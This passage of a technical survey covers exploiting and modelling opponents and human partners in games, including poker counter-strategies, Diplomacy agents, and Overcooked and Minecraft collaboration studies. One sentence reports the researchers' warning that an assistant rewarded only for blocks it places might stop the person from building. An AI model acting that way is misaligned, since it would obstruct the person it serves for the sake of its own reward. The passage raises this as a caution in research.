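### Restricted Nash response

McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed that the designer set a limit on exploitability, then find the policy that scores highest against the model within that limit. This policy is hard to compute, and at first nobody used the method on anything bigger than rock-paper-scissors. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) then gave a more practical way to find the same kind of policy.

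They change the game. With probability $p$, the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise it can play however it likes. The agent does not know which of the two is happening. Its equilibrium policy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. If $G$ is what the agent gains above the value of the original game when the model is right, and $E$ is its exploitability, the response maximises

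$$p\,G - (1-p)\,E$$

At $p = 0$ the result is the ordinary equilibrium policy, and at $p = 1$ it is the best response to the model. For the rock-paper-scissors model above, the agent should play the equilibrium policy when $p$ is below 0.83, the mixture of rock and paper when $p$ is between 0.83 and about 0.95, and always paper when $p$ is higher. Because the opponent's predicted habit is so slight, the agent should act on it only when it is very confident in the model.

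The formula also limits the agent's risk, $E$. The equilibrium policy would score at least zero on it, so the restricted response must too, which means $E$ can be at most $pG/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, the agent can't risk more than it expects to gain. The actual risk may be much smaller. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports experiments with a faster, approximate version in Leduc Hold'em, a form of poker with a six-card deck. Exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, although it could exceed the gain against opponents who were already close to optimal.

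Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale. To model a program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands and counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation. They did this for seven programs and computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model. For the restricted responses, they set $p$ so that exploitability was about 100 in a simplified version of the game. They then played all the responses against all seven programs and a program that played close to equilibrium.

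The most extreme results came from A60, a failed earlier attempt at an exploitative player.

| Policy | Winnings against A60 | Average against the other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 |

The best response won a very large amount from A60 but lost to every other program, in one case by 701, which is almost as bad as folding every hand. The restricted response won over six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and roughly broke even against the rest. But the near-equilibrium program earned 44 more per hand on average than the restricted response against those other opponents.

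A smaller modelling error also harmed the best responses more than the restricted responses. The programs S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the best response built for S1239 won 106, while the one built for S1399 won 75. The corresponding restricted responses won 111 and 105, so for them, using the wrong program's model made little difference.

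Johanson and colleagues then built agents that each had four responses and favoured whichever was earning most. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that the researchers had not modelled, the agent with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, while the agent with best responses did poorly. This is a better test than playing the modelled opponents again, because a player in a competition seldom has a model of the exact opponent it will meet. However, all the opponents were programs, so the results do not show how much a response built from records of human play would win.

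### Safe exploitation

A restricted Nash response accepts some risk of earning less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without taking that risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the idea as tracking the opponent's "gifts" and risking only what the agent has gained from them. An opponent makes a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to an equilibrium policy for the agent.

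Nobody can make a gift in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because every move does equally well against the equilibrium policy. An agent that must stay completely safe therefore can't exploit even an opponent who always plays rock. Gifts become possible if the game has a fourth move that loses to the other three. An opponent who plays it against the equilibrium policy gives away a full point, and the agent's balance rises from 0 to 1. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so the agent can safely play paper for one round. If the opponent plays scissors, the agent loses the point and goes back to the equilibrium policy with a balance of zero.

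In one version of the method, the agent computes a best response to its current model each round and works out how exploitable that response is. If the balance is at least as large as the exploitability, the agent plays the response. Otherwise, it plays an equilibrium policy. It then adds to the balance the expected payoff of its policy against what the opponent did, minus the value of the game. In poker, the agent doesn't know how the opponent would have played other cards, so it assumes the most damaging policy consistent with the action and the cards it saw. This keeps it from counting luck as a gift. Because the balance never goes below zero, the agent's expected winnings over the whole match can't fall below what the equilibrium policy guarantees.

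The method needs an exact equilibrium policy, which developers do not have for the larger forms of poker. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, and programs for it rely on approximations. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's approximate starting policy, and they report gains over that policy in simplified forms of poker. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) makes a similar change, on the grounds that the traditional standard is too strict for large games, where policies are already exploitable. Under such guarantees, if the starting policy can lose 50 a hand to a well-chosen opponent, the agent that builds on it can too.

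### Gain against exploitability

Researchers usually evaluate these methods by plotting the gain against a given opponent on one axis and exploitability on the other. Prediction accuracy affects the gain but does not measure exploitability. Even if the rock-paper-scissors model is perfect and does well on every score in the previous section, an agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, because the opponent can switch to scissors. An opponent can also play predictably on purpose, wait for the agent to adapt and then change tactics. The model would look accurate on the recorded data until that change.

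A single result for gain isn't enough either, since a method may earn more just because it takes more risk. Each value of $p$ gives a different point on the curve, and methods are fairly compared at the same exploitability. Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. In their poker experiments, the curves bent sharply near the best response, so the agent could become much less exploitable while giving up only a little of its gain.

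Recent work still reports both quantities, mostly on small games where researchers can compute them exactly. *StratFormer* (2026) uses Leduc Hold'em for a system that learns to model and exploit its opponents, because the game has only 936 situations that a player can tell apart. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) starts from the restricted Nash response but makes the weight on the opponent model depend on the agent's confidence in that model, as the agent watches an unknown opponent's public actions hand by hand.

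*AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a weaker check. The agent earned more than a baseline against every weak opponent in two small poker games, and it came close to breaking even with an equilibrium policy in Leduc Hold'em. The second result is meant to show that learning to exploit others has not made the agent weaker, but it is weak evidence about exploitability because an equilibrium policy does not adapt to its opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays paper breaks even with the equilibrium policy but loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

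### Games with both allies and rivals

Many situations are partly cooperative and partly competitive. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, adapt the restricted response to two-player games of this kind. The agent weighs its confidence in a prediction against a safety margin that limits how badly it may do if the prediction is wrong. This helps if the other party might be hostile but, as in the kitchen, such protection can be worth much less than successful cooperation.

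Researchers have studied the mixed case in most detail in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win, but winning is almost impossible without support from other players' units. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves. A common scoring system divides one point among the players in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

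Diplomacy is a zero-sum game because the points always add up to one, but it has too many players for the minimax guarantee to apply. The agent DORA learned entirely by self-play, without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly in the full game with anyone other than copies of itself.

Imitating people has the opposite problem. A behaviour clone knows the conventions, but it is often a weaker player than the people it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine the clone with planning in a method called piKL. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the clone $\tau$:

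$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$, the second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For fixed values of $Q$, the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

If the clone gives every action the same probability, piKL is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. If the clone has learned from people's actions, piKL can also represent their habits. For example, adding the onion is worth 2 to the cook described earlier and fetching a plate is worth 1. If the clone has learned that this cook fetches a plate 80% of the time, piKL gives the plate a probability of 78% at $\lambda = 10$, 60% at $\lambda = 1$ and 35% at $\lambda = 0.5$, because lowering $\lambda$ gives the rewards more weight relative to the habit.

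In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the other six players do, so the agent takes up to 30 likely actions for each player and simulates everyone's choices many times. After each simulated round, it updates the average reward of each action and applies a version of the formula again. Its final policy is the average of its policies over all the rounds.

Jacob and colleagues measured how often the program's most likely orders matched those of people in 226 games kept out of training. They also had each version play 700 games against six copies of the clone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted people about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than planning without a penalty and was about 6% more accurate, so staying a little closer to human play made the agent stronger. DORA matched people's orders only 29.1%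 of the time.

In a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL with $\lambda = 0.001$ averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar planner without the penalty and 7.9% for the clone. All three standard errors are below one percentage point. The gap between piKL and the clone is too large to be chance, but the 1.6-point gap between piKL and the other planner could be partly chance.

They also tried the combination in chess and Go, using a standard search method guided by a clone. Top-choice accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated about 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated about 1100. For Go professionals, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The pattern in chess fits their suggestion that stronger players plan further ahead. Giving the search too much weight made predictions less accurate than the clone's. Although the gains in accuracy were small, the combined program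 was much stronger than the clone, winning more than 85% of their games in both chess and Go.

### Diplodocus and the best response to a clone

Bakhtin and colleagues built on piKL to train an agent called Diplodocus. It models the other players with a range of values of $\lambda$, so that some stay close to the clone and others focus more on winning. Diplodocus itself plays with a low $\lambda$, so it predicts human-like behaviour from others but can depart from it when that helps it.

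They compared it with DORA and BRBot. BRBot is an approximate best response to the clone, the approach Carroll and colleagues took in Overcooked. All the agents played in a varied population of programs and then in a tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Assumption about other players | Average score among programs | Average score with people |
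|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like, to varying degrees | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-like, to varying degrees | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Exactly like the clone | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | Like itself | 13% | 13% |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the values of $\lambda$ used in training. They came first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, in a ranking adjusted for opponents' strength. BRBot came sixth and DORA 32nd. The standard errors in the tournament were about four percentage points for all but DORA, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the games with people do not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The games among programs do separate them, with standard errors of only one point, but some of those programs were themselves imitations of people.

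Their explanation for BRBot's lower score is that the clone plays terrible moves more often than people do. A best response to the clone learns to rely on those blunders and misjudges positions in which a real player would defend accurately. The clone would therefore be overestimating human mistakes, whereas the agent in the cooperative game tree did not account for any. If the explanation is right, top-choice accuracy is a poor guide to a model's usefulness here, because the harm comes from the probabilities the model assigns to moves other than its top choice.

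## Does a model that predicts people better make a better partner?

A much more accurate human model usually leads to a better partner. Agents that practised with a model trained on recordings of people have generally worked better with people than agents that expected everyone to play as they do. But small differences in accuracy don't reliably predict which model will lead to the better partner. In two studies that tested agents with simulated people, the human model with the best log loss led to a worse partner than a slightly less accurate model did, because the model with the best log loss was much worse at the task than the people it modelled.

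### Overcooked with and without a human model

Carroll and colleagues tested whether practising with a human model makes an agent a better partner. They had trained two clones for each of their five kitchens. The agent practised with one, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for a person in simulated tests. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the practice partner because they expected a clone to do somewhat worse than the people it copies.

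The researchers compared three ways of training an agent. The first was self-play. The second was population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another and an altered copy of the best one regularly replaces the worst. The third was practice with the clone. In most kitchens, the researchers started this third agent with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because an agent that began with a competent clone tended to let the clone earn all the points and never learned to play well.

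In simulation, the agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the human proxy. When paired with the proxy, they struggled to match even the clone playing in the agent's role. The agent trained with the clone did better. The researchers also trained an agent directly with the proxy used for testing, to see how much better an agent could do. They attribute the gap between this agent and the clone-trained one to the clone's inaccuracy, so a more accurate human model would have helped.

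In the study with people, each of the 60 participants played in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored higher overall than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). A p-value of .01 means that a difference at least this large would arise about 1% of the time if the agents were equally good. The clone-trained agent outscored both in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of them in the other two.

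| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Clone | Clone-trained agent with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions | Good | Beat the other agents and pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work to suit each side | Good | Did the same from one starting position; training worked badly for the other |
| Coordination Ring | Moving around the ring without blocking each other | Good | Beat the other agents and pairs of people |
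| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone | Poor | Did less well |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them | Poor | Did less well |

In the first three kitchens, most clones paired with copies of themselves scored about as much as average people. In the last two, they scored much less. The agent was therefore most successful where the clone was good, as you would expect if the quality of the human model matters. But the pattern comes from only five kitchens, and Carroll and colleagues offer this link as speculation. The two kitchens with poor clones also call for a different kind of teamwork, because players either have to pass objects to each other or can move them faster by doing so.

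In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It would wait there for the person to deliver a soup even when the person had decided to fill the bottom pot. The clone-trained agent learned to use both pots. To learn this, it needed only a training partner who sometimes used the other pot, not a very precise forecast of the person's next step.

The strength of the result depends on which games are included. In many games, the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps because participants knew it was an AI and wanted to see where it would fail. After inspecting the games, the researchers removed 41 of them, 15 each for the clone-trained and population-trained agents and 11 for the self-play agent. With those games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over the population-trained agent was still significant, but its advantage over the self-play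 agent was just short of significance (p = .06).

The advantage may not have disappeared, since the average scores were mostly similar and the extra games mainly made them less certain. But the researchers decided what to exclude after seeing the data, and an agent in public use will also meet people who want to test its limits. The evidence that using a human model works better than self-play when agents play with real people is therefore weaker than it appears from the main result.

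The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people can work out how to get good results from an inflexible agent, which mostly helps the agents trained without human data. The clone was also probably more like the proxy than like the participants, because the clone and the proxy were made with the same method from similar recordings. The agents that played with people came from an earlier round of training than those in the published simulations, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable.

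When the researchers used each model to predict what the participants did, the clones had a much lower log loss than the self-play and population-trained agents, even with a floor on the probabilities. The ranking by log loss therefore matches the ranking by score. However, this compares a reasonable model of people with two very bad ones, so it provides little evidence about choosing between two reasonable models.

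### Eight human models in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues made that finer comparison for their house-building assistant. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant has to infer from what the person builds which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses is the plan. Both players gain a point for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose one for each action that takes it further away.

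Five people built houses in 18 sessions to provide training data for the human models. They worked alone in half of the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers trained three clones: one on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. They then used piKL, which combines a clone with planning, to make a version of each clone that also searches for useful actions. The last two models used no human data. One learned to build by trial and error in a way that approximates the Boltzmann model, and the other used the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero.

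The table gives each model's log loss on people's actions and the share of a house that it completed when it built alone.

| Human model | Log loss, person alone | Log loss, person with assistant | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-style | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
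| Clone, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The models without human data build too fast and predict very badly. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, and a model that gave equal probability to 20,000 actions would have a log loss of 9.9. The Boltzmann-style model had a higher log loss, about 12.2, so it must often have given almost no probability to what people did.

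The clone trained on all the data predicts best but finishes only 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over a long session. Adding search raises the clone's completion to 75% but makes its predictions worse, increasing the log loss from 1.89 to 1.98 on solo sessions and from 1.99 to 2.20 on assisted ones. In the assisted sessions, the clone gave the person's actions a geometric mean probability of about 14%, compared with about 11% for the version with search.

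Next, the researchers trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with every human model. They recorded how much of the house each pair completed and how many blocks the simulated person had to place or break. The assistants trained with piKL models generally did best on both measures, and those trained with the two models that used no human data did worst.

Log loss identified the worst human models for training an assistant but not the best ones. Each piKL model predicted people slightly worse than the clone it was built on, yet the piKL models as a group produced better assistants. This is likely because an assistant that practises with a very slow builder gets less experience with the later stages of building a house, though the experiment does not isolate this cause.

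A single setting determines how closely piKL follows the clone, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values. The value that kept piKL closest to the clone gave a log loss of 1.91 on solo sessions, but the model built only 65% of a house in ten minutes. The value that put most weight on reward gave a log loss of 2.28, and the model built 82%, slightly more than people did. The researchers used the middle value, which gave 1.98 and 75%, accepting slightly less accurate predictions for a model that builds at a human pace.

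All these comparisons between assistants use simulated people, and three of the eight were piKL models. This could favour assistants that practised with piKL, although testing with other models as well reduces the problem.

The trial with real people had 16 participants. Each built a house once for practice and then built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with an expert human assistant, with the assistant trained on the piKL model, and with one trained to imitate a human assistant. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the human 4.0, the piKL-trained assistant 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

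So a human model based on 18 sessions with five people was good enough to train a useful assistant. But the trial included an assistant from only one of the eight human models, so it can't show whether the more accurate clone would have led to a worse assistant for real people.

### Equal log loss and very different partners

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) describe a more extreme case in *Optimal Behavior Prior*. They wanted a human model that works in any Overcooked kitchen of a certain size, but they had games from only 40 of the about $10^{13}$ possible kitchens. The model received the full state of the game, which is harder to learn from than a short list of hand-picked features.

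A neural network normally starts with random weights, so at first it predicts roughly random behaviour. Yang and colleagues argue that people usually play closer to optimally than to randomly, so they trained a self-play agent on many kitchens and used its weights as the starting point for a clone. The clone could then use the scarce recordings to learn how people depart from good play, instead of learning the game from scratch. In another version, they froze every layer except the last, so the recordings could change only how the network converted its internal representation of the game into actions.

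In five test kitchens, the ordinary clone had a log loss of 1.60. The clone that started from good play had 1.70, or 1.61 with the frozen layers, so by this measure there was no reason to prefer the new method. But when the researchers paired each model with a copy of itself, the ordinary clone delivered no soup in any test kitchen. The other two delivered soup and scored much closer to the simulated people they were copying.

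The game runs so fast that people spend around half of their steps waiting, and the ordinary clone reduced its log loss by giving waiting too much probability. When Yang and colleagues scored the waiting steps separately, the clone's log loss on them was even lower than that of the program that had generated the data.

Two very different models can get the same score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person waits half the time and otherwise takes the one sensible action. The first model gives waiting 50% and each of the other five actions 10%, whatever the situation. The second gives the sensible action 90%, waiting 5.6% and the other actions the rest. Both have a log loss of 1.50. When they play, the first waits half the time and otherwise acts at random, while the second plays well but much faster than the person.

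The agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a self-play agent, which is the opposite of what the 2019 study found. The agents trained with the two new clones scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. Training an agent with a human model based on data can therefore be worse than training it without a human model, if the model can't do the task.

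However, this experiment included no real people. The simulated person waited half the time and otherwise followed a sensible plan, with no random errors in its movements or choice of goals. A clone that starts from good play is well suited to such a partner because it mainly has to learn to wait. Yang and colleagues report similar results from preliminary tests with two other simulated people, but real people may depart from good play in ways that are harder to learn from a few games.

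A human-like score is not enough to make a good human model, either. Yang and colleagues fitted three versions of their simulated person to recordings of real people. The version that came closest to people's scores predicted people less well than the version used in the main experiment, with a log loss of 3.19 compared with 1.62. They also point out that a model that had memorised the recordings would score exactly the same as the people in them. It seems sensible to require both reasonable predictions and a human level of skill, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they chose their piKL model.

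### Variety instead of accuracy

Practising with a clone might help only because the clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent encounters more varied situations in training. This could make the agent more robust whether or not the clone resembles people. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training, which should also make an agent more robust, had not solved the problem. But their population had only three agents, all with the same network architecture. They also suggested that the models in a population might not need to be accurate if together they covered the range of human behaviour.

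Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, took this idea further with a method called fictitious co-play. They train several self-play agents and save copies of each at different points in training. The copies range from clumsy to skilled as training progresses, and agents with different random starting weights may develop different habits. They then train a new agent as a best response to the whole collection. The method needs no human data, and none of the practice partners is meant to predict people well.

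They report that the resulting agent scored significantly higher with human partners in a cooking game than agents produced by self-play, population training or practice with a clone. People also strongly preferred to play with it. If this result holds generally, a developer does not need an accurate human model, at least in this kind of game.

Fictitious co-play can only prepare an agent for behaviour that appears in its collection of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) illustrates the problem with a kitchen in which players can make onion or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so self-play agents learn to make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still want to cook with tomatoes, and the fictitious co-play agent spoils that plan. More self-play partners would not help, because all of them are trained to maximise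 the score. The paper proposes including partners with other preferences, which requires some idea of what people might want.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that seeks variety more deliberately. It trains partners to work well with copies of themselves but badly with one another, so that each follows a different convention, and it discourages them from using sabotage to work badly together. In a user study with Overcooked, the CoMeDi agent was the only one that scored higher than an expert human partner (p = .045). The researchers checked whether the agent had found just one convention that people like. They concluded that people followed several conventions, and that the agent did well both because it had learned more than one and because it could handle departures from them. This supports the case for variety, but some of the variety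 helped because it matched what people do.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that combines variety with data on people. It trains a generative model on recorded play, from either simulated agents or people, and uses it to produce many different practice partners. Because the paper assumes that human data is limited, the model can also learn from simulated agents first and then from a smaller amount of human play. This resembles the clone that started from good play, but it produces a range of partners instead of a single human model.

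Whether a varied population or a clone is the better practice partner probably depends on how good the clone is. A clone trained on only a few games can be very poor, as in two of the 2019 kitchens, and a varied population built without human data may then work better. With enough good recordings, a clone should have an advantage, because it can reproduce human habits that no self-play agent would develop.

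The Minecraft and optimal-behaviour studies also offer some support for variety. The clone trained on both solo and assisted sessions predicted people better in each setting than the clones trained on only one kind. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a model using the history of play can represent a mixture of people with different skill levels, so a single model can contain some of the variety that fictitious co-play gets from a collection of partners.

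Yang and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. In most test kitchens, an agent trained across many layouts did at least as well as one trained for that kitchen, even though the specialised agent had practised there with a clone trained on data from that kitchen. A competent human model also helped, so variety and accuracy seem to complement each other. An agent needs partners that cover the range of things people do, and it benefits if common behaviours appear more often than rare ones. To find out whether a population of partners covers a particular kind of behaviour, a developer would need targeted robustness tests as well as an average score.

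### Is the team's score the right measure?

A team's score does not show how much of the work the person had to do. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft simulations, the piKL model completed 90.0% of a house alone and 92.6% with its assistant. But it needed 245 actions alone and only 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house.

A high score can also hide an agent that ignores its partner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore measure interdependence, which is how often one player's action makes possible an action by the other. They describe each action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what becomes true after it). An action $a_j$ by one player and a later action $a_i$ by the other are interdependent if

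$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i)$$

$\text{add}(a_j)$ is the set of facts that the first action makes true, and $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is the set of facts that the second action requires. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action makes "onion on counter" true and the second requires it. The handover is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth.

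Biswas and colleagues tested fictitious co-play and three later methods that also train with a varied population (MEP, HSP and COLE). HSP is designed for partners with unusual preferences, such as the cook who wants tomatoes. They recruited 36 people, including five for a pilot, to play in two kitchens from the 2019 study. Cooperation is optional in Counter Circuit, where one player can make a soup alone, but required in Forced Coordination. The table shows average scores and constructive handovers per game, and how often the agent ignored a person's attempt to start a handover in Counter Circuit.

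| Agent | Score, optional | Handovers, optional | Attempts ignored, optional | Score, required | Handovers, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 |

The correlation between score and handovers was 0.81 where cooperation was required but only 0.19 where it was optional. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable measure of cooperation only where cooperation is required.

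The high correlation is less informative than it looks, because it follows largely from the layout. In Forced Coordination, one player has to pass the other three onions and a plate for every soup. If a soup is worth 20 points, as in the original game, all four averages in the table work out to almost exactly four handovers per soup, so the score and the number of handovers measure nearly the same thing.

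In the optional kitchen, more handovers do not necessarily mean a better partner. Fictitious co-play had the lowest score but the most handovers per soup, about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for COLE. Two cooks who work separately and stay out of each other's way may also be cooperating sensibly, but the measure does not count this as cooperation.

The ignored attempts are stronger evidence of a problem. People often put something down for the agent to use, and agents ignored at least 70% of these attempts in the optional kitchen, compared with 37% to 41% in the required kitchen. The researchers also paired the agents with a program that always placed onions on the counter in Counter Circuit, where passing them is the faster strategy. Fictitious co-play and HSP ignored every onion, and their teams scored zero. COLE ignored 89% and MEP ignored 76%. Training with a varied population had not prepared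 any of these agents for such a partner.

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents with an added reward for constructive handovers. The agents made more handovers, but their scores stayed about the same. The scores don't show whether the extra handovers helped anyone, and the paper does not report testing the retrained agents with people. Rewarding one aspect of teamwork can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding a Minecraft assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, and warned that this might give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

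## Why can a model that is accurate on recorded behaviour fail in use?

An agent that acts on a model's predictions of human behaviour may steer people into situations that the recordings barely cover. The model's errors may be much larger there, and its score on the recordings does not reflect those errors. Most of the evidence comes from driving, where prediction and planning are often separate programs, so researchers can swap one predictor for another and see how the car's driving changes.

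### How a prediction changes what happens next

Suppose a self-driving car is planning to move into the left lane, just ahead of another car. In the recordings, human drivers nearly always waited for a large gap, and the driver behind kept a steady speed. The model therefore predicts a steady speed even when the gap is small. Based on that prediction, the planner classifies a small gap as safe, and the car moves over. The other driver brakes hard. The two cars are now closer together than in almost any recording, so the model has hardly any data on which to base its next prediction. If that prediction is also wrong, the next situation may be even less like the recordings.

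A model can have a low error rate on recordings but a much higher one in use if the agent often encounters situations that are rare in the recordings. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model of driver behaviour is wrong 0.5% of the time in ordinary traffic and 40% of the time after a close merge. If close merges make up 0.2% of the recordings, the model's overall error rate on them is about 0.6%. If the agent spends 20% of its time in such situations, the same model's error rate is 8.4%.

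Planning can make this worse because a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose plans that the model is too optimistic about. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a related result for programs that predict how a whole environment will change. It shows that the average prediction error on the data does not limit how wrong the planner's cost estimates can be when the plans it considers lead to situations outside that data.

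### How errors add up over time

It is possible to put a limit on the damage, but only with a measure of error from the right situations. Let $\pi_H$ be the person's true policy and $\hat\pi_H$ the model. The total variation distance between them in situation $s$ is

$$d(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\hat\pi_H(a \mid s) - \pi_H(a \mid s)\right|$$

The distance between two policies is 0 if they agree and 1 if they have no action in common. If a person fetches a plate 65% of the time and adds an onion the other 35%, and the model gives these actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.05.

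Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and the reward at each step lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Suppose also that at every step, the average of $d(s)$ over the situations that the agent and the real person reach is at most $\varepsilon$. Now imagine running the interaction twice from the same start, once with the person and once with the model, using shared random numbers. While both runs have had the same actions, they are in the same situation. We can set up the random numbers so that the person and the model choose different actions there with a probability of exactly $d(s)$. The chance that the two runs first separate at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. After that, nothing guarantees that they stay similar, so their rewards may differ by up to $r_{\max}$ at step $t$ and at each later step, which makes $T-t+1$ steps in all. If $J$ is the true expected total reward and $\hat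 J$ is the forecast, adding up the steps gives

$$|\hat J - J| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1)\,r_{\max} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,r_{\max}$$

The error can be up to a fraction $\varepsilon(T+1)/2$ of the largest possible total reward, $T r_{\max}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 5.5% for 10 steps, 50.5% for 100 steps and 100% for 199 steps, at which point it is no longer informative. For a 400-step round of Overcooked, a bound of 5% would require an average distance of about 0.00025.

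This is a worst case. Many differences in behaviour don't affect the reward, and people often recover from an odd move. If the distance is at most 1% in every situation, not just on average, the bound for 100 steps falls to about 37%, because differences after the two runs first separate don't add to it. But an agent that uses the forecasts to choose between two plans can lose up to twice the bound, since the forecast may be too high for the plan it picks and too low for the better one. That limit holds only if $\varepsilon$ applies to the situations that both plans lead to, including the plan that the agent doesn't try.

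A recorded-data test doesn't measure this $\varepsilon$, because the people in the recordings were interacting with someone other than the new agent. The error on recordings does limit the damage in one case, when a clone replaces a person and everything else stays the same. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a learner with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the expert's situations can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, since one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered. The clone leaves familiar situations only through its own errors, but when the partner is a new agent, the situations can be unfamiliar from the start, so the error on recordings doesn't limit the damage.

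The method in that paper trains the learner to do well in the situations its own actions lead to, so that mistakes grow only in proportion to $T$. It needs an expert who can give the right action in those situations, which for a human model would mean observing people again with each new version of the agent. The method might still not help, because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, methods that consult the expert again are no better than behaviour cloning.

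### The data must include responses to the agent

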